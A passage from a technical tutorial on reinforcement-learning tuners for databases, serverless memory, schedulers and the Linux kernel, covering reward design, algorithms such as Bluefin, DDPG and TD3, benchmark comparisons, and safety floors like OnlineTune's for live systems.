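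The comparison with the start determines whether the reward is positive or negative. Squaring gives large gains extra weight, so a 10% gain contributes 0.21 and a 50% gain contributes 1.25. The last factor increases the reward when the latest step helped and increases the penalty when it hurt. The following made-up example starts at 1,000 transactions per second.

| Step | Transactions per second | Change from start | Change from previous step | Reward |
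|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | +20% | +20% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1,500 | +50% | +25% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1,400 | +40% | −7% | 0 |
| 4 | 800 | −20% | −43% | −0.63 |
| 5 | 900 | −10% | +13% | −0.18 |

Without the special rule, step 3 would have earned 0.90 for making things worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested three simpler rewards on three workloads. When the reward compared performance only with the previous step, the agent learned slowly and performed worse, because it could get a positive reward while the database was still slower than at the start. When the reward compared performance only with the starting point, the agent learned fastest but reached the lowest performance. Leaving out the special rule hardly changed the final performance, but training took much longer.

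One drawback of comparing with the previous step is that the same performance can earn different rewards depending on what came before. In the example, 1,400 transactions per second earned nothing, but it would have earned 1.34 if the agent had reached it directly from 1,000.

The formula can even reward the agent more for repeatedly undoing and regaining its progress than for keeping it. Suppose the best setting gives 3,000 transactions per second. If the agent keeps that setting, the throughput reward is 8 per round. If it alternates between the starting setting and the best one, it earns 0 and 24, an average of 12. Alternating earns more whenever the best setting more than doubles the starting throughput. Such a gain is plausible, since Van Aken and colleagues raised MySQL 5.6 from 113 transactions per second to 1,514 by changing two default values. When CDBTune tunes a customer's database,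 it limits the consequences by stopping after at most five steps and recommending the best setting it found.

To help the agent learn from less data, Van Aken and colleagues removed both comparisons from their version of CDBTune's algorithm, so each reward depends only on the current result. They also changed how the agent trains, so comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the simpler reward seems the better default for a tuner that runs continuously, because the agent can't gain by making performance worse first. If the machines' speed drifts, a recent measurement from similar machines with fixed settings is a more useful baseline than the agent's previous result.

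A crash produces no measurement, so the designer has to choose the reward for it. In CDBTune, log files could fill the disk and crash the database, so Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a reward of about −100 when this happened. Because crashes were frequent early in training and became rare only later, this kind of training is acceptable on a test copy of the database but not on a live one.

### Combining several goals

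CDBTune calculates one reward for throughput and one for latency, then adds them using weights that sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues used 0.4 for throughput and 0.6 for latency in their experiments, but users can choose other weights. A tuner can instead maximize throughput under a constraint, such as keeping p99 latency below 200 milliseconds. PLRTune, a reinforcement-learning tuner by Yang and colleagues, uses throughput divided by p95 latency.

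These methods can choose different settings from the same measurements. In this invented example, the weighted sum counts one extra millisecond of latency the same as losing one request per second. For simplicity, all three methods use 99th-percentile (p99) latency.

| Setting | Requests per second | p99, milliseconds | Weighted sum | Below 200 ms? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 260 | 1,040 | no | 5.0 |
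| B | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | yes | 6.7 |
| C | 400 | 40 | 360 | yes | 10.0 |

A scores highest under the weighted sum, B under the constraint and C under the ratio. If the operator has promised customers a response within 200 milliseconds, A is too slow, and C is fast enough but handles less than half as much traffic as B.

A different weight would change the result. If each millisecond of latency offsets three requests per second, B has the highest weighted sum, and if it offsets six, C does. The right weight is hard to know before seeing the results, and a weight that works for one kind of traffic may not work for another. A weighted sum also allows the agent to increase latency by any amount if throughput rises enough to compensate. A limit on latency prevents this, and many operators already have such a limit in their contracts or internal targets.

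Constraints have weaknesses too. The agent gets no credit for reducing latency from 190 to 50 milliseconds, even though users would notice. If every setting over the limit receives the same penalty, the agent can't distinguish a small violation from a large one. One solution is to use throughput as the reward when p99 is within the limit, and otherwise a negative number that grows with the excess. Setting A would then score −60. The operator should also set the limit somewhat below the promised value, because a setting that averages 195 milliseconds will often go over 200.

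A constraint in the reward is a penalty, so it lowers the score only after users have experienced slow responses. Preventing bad settings requires a separate safeguard, such as the performance floor in OnlineTune, a tuner for live databases.

PLRTune's ratio of throughput to latency needs no weight, but its results are easy to misread. In a benchmark with a fixed number of simulated clients that wait for each reply before sending the next request, throughput tends to rise as latency falls, so the ratio counts much the same improvement twice. When Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to continue tuning from a hint-based tuner's setting, the score rose by 18%, from about 144 to about 170, but about 9% more throughput and 8% lower p95 latency would produce that gain.

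### Memory against slow starts in Azure Functions

Azure Functions is a Microsoft service that runs small pieces of customers' code on request. Customers pay for each run, not for the memory their code occupies. If the code is already in memory when a request arrives, it starts immediately. Otherwise the service must first load it from storage, which is called a cold start. Keeping all customers' code in memory would avoid cold starts but would be extremely expensive.

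Two parameters control this trade-off. Prewarm is the time the service waits after a run before loading the code again, and keepalive is how long the code then stays in memory. An existing policy uses the 5th percentile of each application's past gaps between requests to set prewarm, and the 99th percentile to set keepalive.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested 35 combinations of percentiles in a simulator that replayed two weeks of requests to about 22,000 applications. Lowering keepalive from the 99th percentile to the 95th reduced wasted memory by 15% and increased cold starts by less than 9%. This saves Microsoft memory but makes its customers wait longer. The simulator can't determine whether the change is worthwhile, because that depends on how much a cold start matters. To use a weighted sum, someone would have to decide how much wasted memory is acceptable to avoid one cold start. With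 a constraint, Microsoft could instead minimise wasted memory without letting cold starts rise above their current rate.

SelfTune then tuned the two parameters separately for each application, with either wasted memory or the number of cold starts as the reward. An agent rewarded only for wasting less memory could keep nothing in memory, which would make every start a cold one. The reward didn't rule out this useless solution, but the agent avoided it in the tests, probably because it started from sensible values and moved in small steps. When Karthikeyan and colleagues applied the learned values to the following week's requests, wasted memory was nearly 10% lower than with the best shared values, and cold starts were no worse.

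A larger test with 14 weeks of requests gave similar results. Compared with the existing policy, SelfTune wasted 12.5% less memory and caused 0.5% more cold starts. These figures may be optimistic because Karthikeyan and colleagues tried several starting values and reported the best results. The simulator also assumed that all applications use the same amount of memory.

They calculated the percentage of cold starts for each application and reported the 75th percentile across applications. The quarter of applications with the most cold starts could have even more without changing that figure. A separate limit for each application would protect the customers running these applications, although applications with very few requests would need a longer measurement window.

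## Choosing the learning algorithm and running it

Reinforcement learning suits tuning problems where the workload keeps changing, the service needs a new decision every hour or day, and engineers can measure only the settings they run. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, a simpler method may work just as well.

Workloads can vary a lot between clusters and over time. When Karthikeyan and colleagues let SelfTune choose how often Microsoft's Workload Manager checks each machine, the median interval settled at about 6 minutes in one cluster, 10 minutes in another and 2.6 seconds in a third, although the last two had started from the same default. In their Azure Functions simulations, the best values for more than a quarter of the sampled applications changed substantially between August and October.

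A live service runs one setting at a time, so engineers can't find out how a different setting would have handled the same hour of traffic. On a test copy, they can replay that hour as often as they like, which lets them use methods that compare many settings under identical conditions.

Plain search is enough for a small, fixed problem. In the Azure Functions study, Karthikeyan and colleagues simulated every combination of shared values in under three hours and saw no need for a more sophisticated search. They used SelfTune only to choose separate values for each application. Plain search also beat language-model agents on InferenceBench, which a later section covers. As a rough guide, a weekend is long enough for 288 ten-minute tests, so a problem with fewer possible configurations than that doesn't need a learning agent unless its workload changes.

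### Bluefin, step by step

SelfTune's algorithm, Bluefin, is a bandit method for parameters with numerical values. It stores one number for each parameter in a list w, rescaled so that a buffer size in gigabytes and a timeout in seconds have similar ranges. Each round has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction u of length 1. With a single parameter, u is either +1 or −1.
2. Move a small distance δ in that direction, to w + δu.
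3. Convert the result to real parameter values and run the service with them.
4. Receive the reward r.
5. Update w using the learning rate η, which controls the size of the step:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{\delta}\, r\, u$$

For example, one parameter might have w = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so that η/δ is 0.1. The reward might be 0.7 when the parameter is set slightly above its current value and 0.6 when it is set slightly below.

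| Direction u | Value tried | Reward | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.57 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.44 |

The two directions are equally likely, so the average new value is 0.505, a step of +0.005 towards the better side. Ordinary hill climbing would take the same step, because the reward rises by 0.1 between 0.4 and 0.6, a slope of 0.5, and η times the slope is 0.005. Bluefin therefore moves up the slope on average, even though no single round measures it.

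Single steps are very noisy. Both rewards are positive, so w moves towards whichever value Bluefin has just tried, even the worse one. Each move is at least 12 times as large as the average step. If the slope and the rewards stayed the same, the random part of the movement would exceed the progress until about round 170. SelfTune's case studies took only about 20 rounds, presumably because the differences between settings were larger than in this example.

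If engineers can measure two settings under the same conditions, as in a simulator, they can remove most of this noise. The two-point version of Bluefin tries both sides of w and uses the difference:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{2\delta}\,\big[\,r(w+\delta u) - r(w-\delta u)\,\big]\,u$$

In the example, this gives 0.05 × 0.1 = +0.005 whichever direction comes up. On a live service, traffic changes between consecutive rounds, so the difference between their results would include the effect of that change.

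Another remedy, which the published algorithm doesn't include, is to subtract the typical reward in earlier rounds from each new reward. If the typical reward is 0.65, the two rewards become +0.05 and −0.05, and w moves to 0.505 in both cases. This reduces the noise in the steps without changing their average.

When a parameter takes only certain values, the distance δ in step 3 has to be large enough to reach the next permitted value. For example, if a parameter moves in steps of 5, Bluefin rounds w to the nearest whole number and multiplies by 5. With w = 2.3 and δ = 0.1, it would try 2.2 or 2.4, which both give a real value of 10. The agent would then be testing the same setting in both directions, and w would drift at random.

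Karthikeyan and colleagues recommend a learning rate of about δ², as in the example. For the Workload Manager, they used a month of measurements to choose δ and η, and found that one choice worked in every cluster. In theory both should shrink towards zero over time, but they kept them constant so the agent could keep following changes in the workload. The drawback is that the service always runs slightly altered settings.

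Bluefin also explores only near its current position, so it can settle on a good setting and miss a better one further away. It slows down as the number of parameters grows, because with m parameters the average step is η/m times the slope. This slowdown is another reason to shorten the list of parameters before tuning starts.

### Adding parameters with named options

Bluefin can't tune a parameter such as a cache's rule for discarding old entries, because the options are named and have no natural order, so there is no slope to follow between them. OPPerTune's algorithm, HybridBandits, uses Bluefin for numerical parameters and a method called exponential weights for parameters with named options.

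HybridBandits gives every combination of named options a probability, which starts equal for all of them. In each round, it usually draws a combination according to these probabilities, but with a small probability ε it picks one completely at random. It runs the service with that combination and Bluefin's numerical values, and uses the single reward to update both parts. For the combination c that it tried, with an overall chance p̃ of being drawn, the update is

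$$p_c \leftarrow p_c \, e^{\,\eta\, r/\tilde p_c}$$

It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the agent tries A and receives a reward of 0.7, the exponent is 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.14, and A's probability rises to about 0.535 after rescaling. If it tries B and receives 0.6, B's probability rises to about 0.530. As with Bluefin, whichever option the agent tries becomes more probable, but the better option gains slightly more on average.

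Dividing the reward by the probability corrects for how often the agent tries each option. An option with a 10% chance is picked in about one round in ten, so its reward is multiplied by ten each time. Occasional random picks keep every probability from getting too close to zero, which limits the size of this correction.

Somashekar and colleagues tested HybridBandits on the social-network application at 3,600 requests per second. HybridBandits had a p95 latency of 32.7 milliseconds, compared with 38.6 for Bluefin, which left the named options at their defaults. Bayesian optimisation, which can handle both kinds of parameter, ended with nearly twice the latency of HybridBandits and varied a lot between trials.

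The 15% gain doesn't mean that the agent found the best combination of settings. The application has 16 parameters with named options. Even with two options each, that makes 65,536 combinations, and the agent can't have compared more than a tiny fraction of them in at most 50 rounds. Somashekar and colleagues suggest reducing the number by using OPPerTune's selector to keep only the most influential named options. They expect the algorithm to converge for some kinds of reward function but haven't proved it.

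### Deep reinforcement learning and its appetite for data

Bluefin and HybridBandits don't look at the state of the system. Deep reinforcement learning does, and can learn to choose one setting when a database is short of memory and another when it is waiting for the disk. CDBTune, the subject of *An End-to-End Automatic Cloud Database Tuning System Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks:

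- The actor takes the database's internal measurements, such as counts of disk reads and waiting transactions, and outputs a value for every parameter.
- The critic takes the same measurements together with the actor's proposed values, and predicts the total reward that will follow.

After each round, CDBTune stores the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It trains the critic on batches of these records, so that its prediction Q(s, a) moves closer to

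$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s'))$$

where μ(s′) is the setting the actor would choose next. This is the Q-learning rule from the first section, except that the actor supplies the next action. With a table, the agent could look up the best of a few actions, but it can't check every possible combination of hundreds of continuous values. The actor then learns from the critic. The algorithm works out how a small change to each parameter value would alter the critic's prediction, and adjusts the actor to produce values that the critic rates higher.

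This design needs many samples because the actor can be only as good as the critic. Early in training, the critic has data on few settings and its predictions for the rest are unreliable, so the actor may move towards a setting that performs badly. The critic also has to learn how dozens of measurements and dozens of parameters jointly affect performance, whereas Bluefin stores one number per parameter. Vaquero and Cuadrado's 100,000 random settings of Spark show roughly how much data a team may collect before deploying a deep agent.

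### What the head-to-head tests found

Karthikeyan and colleagues compared Bluefin with three other methods on the Kubernetes autoscaler. Each method tuned four processor-related parameters for a small web service under a load of up to 10,000 requests per second. Each method had 50 rounds of 15 minutes at peak traffic. They then deployed each method's best setting five times.

| Method | Throughput, % (mean ± standard deviation) | Rounds until its best setting |
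|---|---|---|
| Bluefin | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 12 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 83.9 ± 3.1 | 14 |
| DDPG | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 50 |
| ε-greedy bandit | 71.2 ± 4.3 | 13 |

The ε-greedy bandit treats every parameter value as a separate option, so a good result at 30 seconds does not make it more likely to try 31.

The researchers designed Bluefin themselves, and the 50-round budget put DDPG at a disadvantage. They had DDPG spend the first 25 rounds exploring, which left 25 to use what it had learned. It found its best setting in the last round, so it may still have been improving. The result is a fair guide for a team with half a day of peak traffic to learn from, but it doesn't show how DDPG would do with more.

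Bluefin's lead over Bayesian optimisation is also doubtful. Karthikeyan and colleagues call it statistically significant, but an ordinary t-test on the means and standard deviations in the table gives a p-value of about 0.24. Both methods raised throughput by more than 75% over the defaults, so either would have been a good choice for this fixed, repeated workload.

In a second test, the same four methods tuned 85 parameters of the social-network application, starting from a p95 latency of 31.1 milliseconds. All four finished between 19.5 and 20.2 milliseconds, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. Bluefin reached its best value in 8 rounds, while the ε-greedy bandit took 30, Bayesian optimisation 41 and DDPG 50. Eight rounds are far too few to average out the noise across 85 parameters, but Karthikeyan and colleagues point out that only a few of the parameters matter much,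 and luck may also have helped. The methods differed far more in how badly the application performed during learning, which the next section covers.

DDPG did much better when it had more data. In the replayed Microsoft Teams traffic, Somashekar and colleagues gave a lightweight version of DDPG 756 rewards, along with measurements of processor and memory use. The table shows hourly p95 latency in milliseconds for clusters 1, 2 and 3.

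| Method | Rewards used | Median hour | Worst hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 separate HybridBandits agents | 756 | 10.6 / 9.5 / 10.9 | 19.3 / 21.0 / 36.7 |
| DDPG | 756 | 10.4 / 8.3 / 9.2 | 23.2 / 18.4 / 32.6 |
| One OPPerTune tree | 252 | 10.1 / 8.5 / 7.9 | 23.7 / 17.1 / 33.4 |

DDPG beat the separate agents on five of the six figures and roughly matched the tree, which needed a third as many rewards. The main advantage of the simpler methods is therefore speed. With enough rewards, a deep agent can reach similar performance, and operators don't have to decide in advance how to divide the service among agents, though they do have to design a state description.

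### Learning how to search before deployment

A team can also train a deep agent in a simulator and then use it on real systems with only a few trials on each. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for cluster schedulers, which assign jobs to machines.

A scheduler such as the one in Kubernetes first rules out machines that can't run the job, for instance because they have too little memory. It then gives each remaining machine several scores and adds them up. One score is higher for machines that are already busy, which packs jobs tightly, and another is higher for machines that can download the job's data quickly. The scheduler usually gives the scores equal weight, although the best balance depends on the jobs and the hardware.

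The agent chooses weights for eight scores. It has five trials for each cluster and workload, and the first always uses the default weights. Its state contains a coarse description of the cluster and workload, plus the weights and results of the trials so far. The reward is zero until the last trial, when it is the percentage improvement of the agent's best result over the default. The agent therefore learns how to search, including which weights to try next after a disappointing result. This requires planning ahead, because an early trial can be worth running for its information alone.

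Asenov and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a relative of DDPG that also rewards the agent for varying its choices. Each network has three layers of 512 units, or more than half a million connections. They trained the agent on three types of simulated cluster with 30 to 180 machines, and gave it only a rough description of each one so that it wouldn't memorise the training clusters.

On ten test cases similar to the training ones, the agent's score was 33% better than with fixed weights and 20% better than the best of three other search methods. On ten cases with new types of cluster, new workloads and 200 to 400 machines, the gains were 20% and 6%. The other search methods, which included Bayesian optimisation, had the same five trials per case but no prior training. Five trials is very few for tuning eight weights, so the comparison mainly measures the value of prior training. That training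 takes time and computing, though not much in a simulator.

All these results come from simulation, and a real scheduler could behave differently. The reward counts only the best of the five trials, so training does not teach the agent to avoid terrible ones. Engineers should therefore run the trials on a test cluster.

### Training a language model to tune the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has more than 18,000 build options, and many combinations won't compile or start. Testing a combination means rebuilding the kernel, installing it, restarting the machine and running a benchmark. An agent that started with no knowledge would waste most of its trials. *TuneAgent* instead starts from Qwen2.5, a general language model with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and trains it by reinforcement learning.

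The training set contains over 3,000 examples, each with a small group of related options and a goal such as faster file access. The model writes out its reasoning, can look things up in a collection of kernel documentation and past tuning results, and then gives its choice. Its reward has three parts:

- The format reward is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.
- The answer reward is 1 if the change is valid, for example if a number lies within its permitted range, and 0 otherwise.
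- The performance reward is an estimate of how much faster each change will make the system. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplies the estimate, so training doesn't have to rebuild and test a kernel every time.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model receives only the format and answer rewards, so it learns to produce valid changes, and the second adds the performance reward. Both phases use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 2, 2, 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. The fourth answer gets a score of (3 − 2)/0.7, or about +1.4, and becomes more likely, while the third gets about −1.4 and becomes less likely. Subtracting the average reduces noise in the same way as the correction to Bluefin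 described earlier.

The researchers tested the resulting kernels on UnixBench, a set of operating-system benchmarks, and counted a configuration as valid if the kernel compiled and started. The default kernel scored 627.2.

| Rewards used to train the 7-billion-parameter model | UnixBench score | Valid configurations |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 619.6 | 58.4% |
| format | 643.8 | 62.2% |
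| format and performance | 654.3 | 63.3% |
| format and answer | 644.4 | 78.7% |
| all three | 662.2 | 93.8% |

The full version beat the default by 5.6%. More than half of the improvement over the original model came from the format reward alone, which contains no information about speed. The answer reward did the most to make the configurations valid, but about one in 16 still failed, so every new kernel needs testing on a spare machine.

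The tuned kernel was about 18% faster than the default at passing data between programs, but about 4% slower on the shell-script test. On real applications, performance improved by up to 51.8% for the web server Nginx, 8.6–9.4% for PostgreSQL and 1.5–3.8% for the data store Redis.

The main limitation is that the performance reward is estimated rather than measured. The model learns which changes GPT-4o-mini predicts will improve speed, so it also learns any errors in those predictions. The benchmark results are real measurements, so the estimates were evidently good enough to help, but an agent trained on measured speed might do better.

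The comparison also leaves open whether special training is worth the effort. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, scored 650.5 without any training on kernel tuning, achieving two-thirds of TuneAgent's gain over the default. The general models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may close the gap. The researchers left out tuners based on conventional machine learning because they found no public versions they could reproduce, so the results don't show whether a language model tunes the kernel better than, say, Bayesian optimisation over a short list of options.

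### Using written advice to give an agent a better start

Yang and colleagues use a language model for a smaller job. Their database tuner, PLRTune, takes advice from manuals and blogs to find a decent setting quickly, and leaves the fine-tuning to a conventional agent. It works in three phases:

1. PLRTune runs the workload with 2,500 widely spread settings and ranks the parameters by their effect. It keeps the top 50, out of 150 for MySQL or 100 for PostgreSQL. It also condenses the database's internal measurements, from 74 to 13 numbers for MySQL and from 112 to 17 for PostgreSQL.
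2. A language model extracts hints from the texts, such as setting a buffer to a certain fraction of memory. PLRTune tries weighted combinations of these hints for eight rounds. It also drops hints that earlier runs associated with worse performance.
3. An actor-critic agent starts from the resulting setting and adjusts the 50 chosen parameters.

The agent uses TD3, an improved version of DDPG. DDPG's critic tends to overestimate the value of some settings, and the actor then learns to choose those settings. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions. It also updates the actor less often, so the critics' predictions can become more accurate between updates.

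Within a limit of 100 minutes, PLRTune found better settings than its rivals on all nine benchmark workloads. Its final results beat the best rival's by 9.5% on average, with gains from 0.16% on long analytical queries to almost 15% on MySQL writes. The rivals that also used written advice improved quickly and then stalled. HUNTER, a reinforcement-learning tuner without such advice, improved more slowly, but it had only one machine here and normally tests settings on several copies of the database at once. On one workload, Yang and colleagues replaced TD3 with DDPG and then with a form of Bayesian optimisation, and both did worse.

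They also report that PLRTune matched the best rival's result 9 times faster on average. Two workloads with speed-ups of 25 and 32 times pull that average up, and the median is about 5 times. More importantly, the average seems to leave out the first phase, because its 2,500 runs at 60 seconds each would take almost 42 hours, which can't fit into a 100-minute limit.

An operator can reuse the list of important parameters for other databases with the same type of workload, and PLRTune still performed best when the researchers moved it to smaller and larger servers. PLRTune saved about 50 minutes per database on average, so it would take roughly 50 similar databases to make up for the time spent on the first phase. A cloud provider could easily have that many, unlike a company with one database.

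### Keeping the agent running

The agent's computing needs are rarely a reason to choose one algorithm over another. SelfTune needs at most five arithmetic operations per update on each Workload Manager machine, and Karthikeyan and colleagues added it with fewer than 50 lines of code. Somashekar and colleagues found that one OPPerTune server could handle 2,226 requests per second with Bluefin, 1,540 with HybridBandits and 594 with DDPG, but only 1.5 with a standard Bayesian optimisation library. Even that rate would support about 450 agents with ten-minute rounds, since each round takes two requests.

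Rewards are usually the scarce resource. If several machines have the same hardware and similar traffic, they can share one agent and try different settings at the same time, so ten machines supply ten rewards per round. This works badly if the machines differ, because results from one machine won't reliably apply to the others.

Rewards can also arrive late, for example when a job takes hours to finish. Because each reward is sent with an identifier, the service can keep running with its current values in the meantime, and only the learning slows down. The agent's record of what it has learned should be stored outside its own memory so that a restart doesn't erase it. OPPerTune keeps this record in a database.

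The table matches common situations to the methods in this section.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred settings at most, and a workload that stays the same | Test every setting on a copy | The result goes out of date if the workload changes |
| Too many settings to test, slow tests and a fixed workload | Bayesian optimisation | It assumes that a setting always performs the same |
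| A live service with changing traffic and numerical parameters | Bluefin | Single steps are noisy, and it can miss a better setting far away |
| The same, with a few named options | HybridBandits | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| A live service whose machines or types of job differ | OPPerTune's decision tree | It needs facts about each job or machine before choosing a setting |
| Hundreds of rewards or more, and useful internal measurements | Deep reinforcement learning, such as DDPG or TD3 | It performs poorly until it has enough data |
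| Many clusters, a good simulator and few trials on each cluster | An agent trained in advance to search, as in *Learning to Score* | The evidence so far comes only from simulation |
| Dozens of similar databases with good documentation | Written hints followed by TD3, as in PLRTune | Each type of workload needs about 42 hours of measurements first |
| Thousands of options with strict rules and very slow tests | A trained language model, as in TuneAgent | Some configurations fail, and the training reward is an estimate |

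## Limiting harm while the agent tries settings on a live system

Tuners that find equally good settings can do very different amounts of harm while searching. Karthikeyan and colleagues measured this harm in the test described earlier, where four methods tuned 85 parameters of the social-network application. Each of the 50 rounds lasted 15 minutes, with traffic at 500 requests per second. The first row of the table gives p95 latency with each method's best setting, and the other rows show how p95 latency varied across the rounds.

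| p95 latency, milliseconds | Bluefin | Bayesian optimisation | ε-greedy bandit | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 19.5 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Median round | 20.5 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 20.6 |
| 75th-percentile round | 21.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 22.1 |
| 95th-percentile round | 28.3 | 76,542 | 67,640 | 148,543 |

The final results were almost identical, but Bayesian optimisation, the ε-greedy bandit and DDPG all pushed p95 latency above a minute in their worst two or three rounds. With DDPG it reached about 149 seconds. DDPG was nearly as good as Bluefin in three-quarters of its rounds, so an operator who looked only at typical rounds would have missed the problem.

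Even a moderately bad setting can cause such long delays, because queues build up. Suppose 500 requests arrive every second and a setting cuts the service's capacity by 15%, to 425 requests per second. The queue grows by 75 requests per second. After 15 minutes it holds 67,500 requests, and the next one waits 67,500 / 425, or about 159 seconds.

Bluefin probably did better because it moves only a short distance from its current values, while DDPG and the ε-greedy bandit spent their first 25 rounds exploring. Small steps reduce the risk but don't remove it, since nothing in Bluefin's update rule prevents it from choosing a bad setting.

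### A floor at default performance

*Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes OnlineTune, which predicts how badly a setting could perform before trying it. It uses Bayesian optimisation, not reinforcement learning, but the paper compares it with methods including DDPG and the reinforcement-learning tuner QTune.

Their motivation was a test of two earlier tuners, CDBTune and the Bayesian tuner OtterTune, on a MySQL database running the TPC-C benchmark. Both found good settings, but 50–70% of the settings they recommended were worse than the default. The database also hung twice because the tuners had given it more memory than the machine had. When the researchers gradually changed the mix of transactions, the best settings performed worse than the default after 75 minutes.

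OnlineTune sets a floor τ, normally the performance the database would have with its default values under the current traffic. In each round it receives a context c, which describes that traffic, and looks for the setting θ with the best performance f that stays above the floor:

$$\max_{\theta} f(\theta, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\theta, c) \ge \tau$$

A round lasts three minutes and goes as follows:

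1. OnlineTune describes the traffic by the number of queries per second, the kinds of query, and the database's own estimates of how many rows the queries will read.
2. It picks a statistical model fitted to earlier rounds with similar traffic.
3. It lists candidate settings close to the best one found so far.
4. It removes every candidate that the model can't rule out as worse than the floor.
5. It removes candidates that break a set of expert rules.
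6. It runs the most promising candidate left and adds the result to its data.

The model, a Gaussian process, gives two numbers for each candidate. One is the expected performance μ, and the other is the uncertainty σ, which is small near settings the tuner has already tried and grows with distance. OnlineTune accepts a candidate only if its lower bound is above the floor:

$$\mu - \beta\sigma > \tau$$

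A larger β makes the tuner more cautious. It usually runs the accepted candidate with the highest upper bound, μ + βσ, which favours settings that might perform very well. Sometimes it instead runs an uncertain candidate at the edge of the safe area, to find out whether the area can grow.

For example, take a floor of 1,000 transactions per second and β = 2.

| Candidate | Expected | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
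|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,080 | 30 | 1,020 | 1,140 | accept and run |
| B | 1,200 | 150 | 900 | 1,500 | reject |
| C | 1,050 | 15 | 1,020 | 1,080 | accept, but A has a higher upper bound |

An ordinary Bayesian tuner would probably run B, which has the highest expected performance and the highest upper bound. OnlineTune rejects B because its performance could drop to 900. But if B is close to A, running A also reduces the uncertainty about B. If that uncertainty falls to 80 while the expected value stays at 1,200, B's lower bound becomes 1,040, and OnlineTune can run it in the next round.

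This test makes bad rounds rare but doesn't rule them out. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution and β is 2, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the floor has about a 2.3% chance of performing below it. Over 400 rounds, a tuner that always chose such borderline settings would have about nine unsafe rounds, even if the model's uncertainty estimates were correct.

The model is also less reliable far from the settings it has data on, so OnlineTune searches only a small region around the best of those settings. The region initially extends 5% of each parameter's range. It doubles after a series of improvements and halves after a series of failures. When the search stalls, OnlineTune switches to searching along a single line through the best setting, sometimes changing only one important parameter. It can then look further away without covering every combination.

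The expert rules come from MysqlTuner, a script that recommends values from simple checks, such as whether the buffers fit in the machine's memory. Some are only rules of thumb, so if the model repeatedly recommends a setting that a rule forbids, OnlineTune tries the setting and relaxes the rule if the results keep turning out safe. Operators can require more evidence before OnlineTune relaxes the rules they trust most. They should not let it test settings that break rules against crashes or data loss, because a single trial could cause either.

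### How well the floor held

Zhang and colleagues tuned 40 MySQL parameters that can be changed without a restart. They ran three benchmarks for 400 rounds each and kept changing the mix of queries. The starting values and the performance floor came from experienced administrators, which made the floor much harder to meet than one based on MySQL's own defaults.

The tuners designed for offline use, including DDPG and QTune, caused several system failures, and between 22% and 98% of the settings they recommended were unsafe. OnlineTune caused no failures and recommended 91.0–99.5% fewer unsafe settings. If the 91.0% reduction is relative to the 22% rate and the 99.5% reduction is relative to the 98% rate, OnlineTune had roughly two to eight unsafe rounds out of 400.

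Its total performance over each run was 16–22% better than with the administrators' values and 14–165% better than with the offline tuners. Including every bad round in these totals is right for a live database, but it puts the offline tuners at a disadvantage because their designers expected them to make mistakes on a copy.

OnlineTune had more trouble with sudden changes in workload. Another test switched every 100 rounds between the transactions of TPC-C and the complex analytical queries of the JOB benchmark. Right after the first switch, OnlineTune ran several settings with latency slightly over the limit. It adapted faster when JOB came back, because it had kept the model from the first time. On six hours of traffic from a real application, it ran several unsafe settings at the beginning, all within 10% of default performance. Overall, it did 39% better than the administrators' values.

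The researchers also removed the safeguards one at a time:

- Without the lower-bound test, OnlineTune recommended far more unsafe settings than it did without the expert rules, which cover only a few of the ways a setting can go wrong.
- Without the expert rules, most of the unsafe settings involved parameters with special values, such as thread_concurrency, where 0 means no limit but 1 lets only one thread work at a time. The missing rule forbids values below half the number of processors.
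- Without the small region, the tuner tried more unsafe settings and spent too much time at the extremes of the parameter ranges.

Caution can slow the search. On a version of TPC-C that didn't change, OnlineTune took 176 rounds, or almost nine hours, to get within 10% of the estimated best performance, compared with 74 rounds for ordinary Bayesian optimisation and 76 for DDPG. OnlineTune's final improvement was 17.0%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. But OnlineTune finished ahead of both on the other two benchmarks, so staying near good settings sometimes also helps the search.

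### What the floor depends on

OnlineTune assumes that the operator knows at least one safe setting to start from. For most services this is simply the current one.

It also assumes that the operator can predict default performance for any traffic, which is harder, because a database running a trial setting can't run the default at the same time. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model on past records or observing the default for some time first. If the prediction is 10% too low, the tuner will accept settings that are 10% worse than the default. If it is too high, the tuner may reject everything, including the default. An operator with many similar machines could instead leave a few on the default and use their current performance as the floor.

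If a setting counts as "safe" when it performs no worse than the default, a poor default gives weak protection. In one test, OnlineTune started from MySQL's defaults, which give the main buffer 128 megabytes, compared with the administrators' 13 gigabytes. It needed about 150 rounds, or seven and a half hours, to catch up with the run that started from the administrators' values.

OnlineTune recommended more unsafe settings with five-second rounds than with one-minute rounds, because performance varied a lot between measurements even when the setting stayed the same. Longer rounds avoid this problem but keep a bad setting running for longer.

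### Bad settings that barely affect throughput

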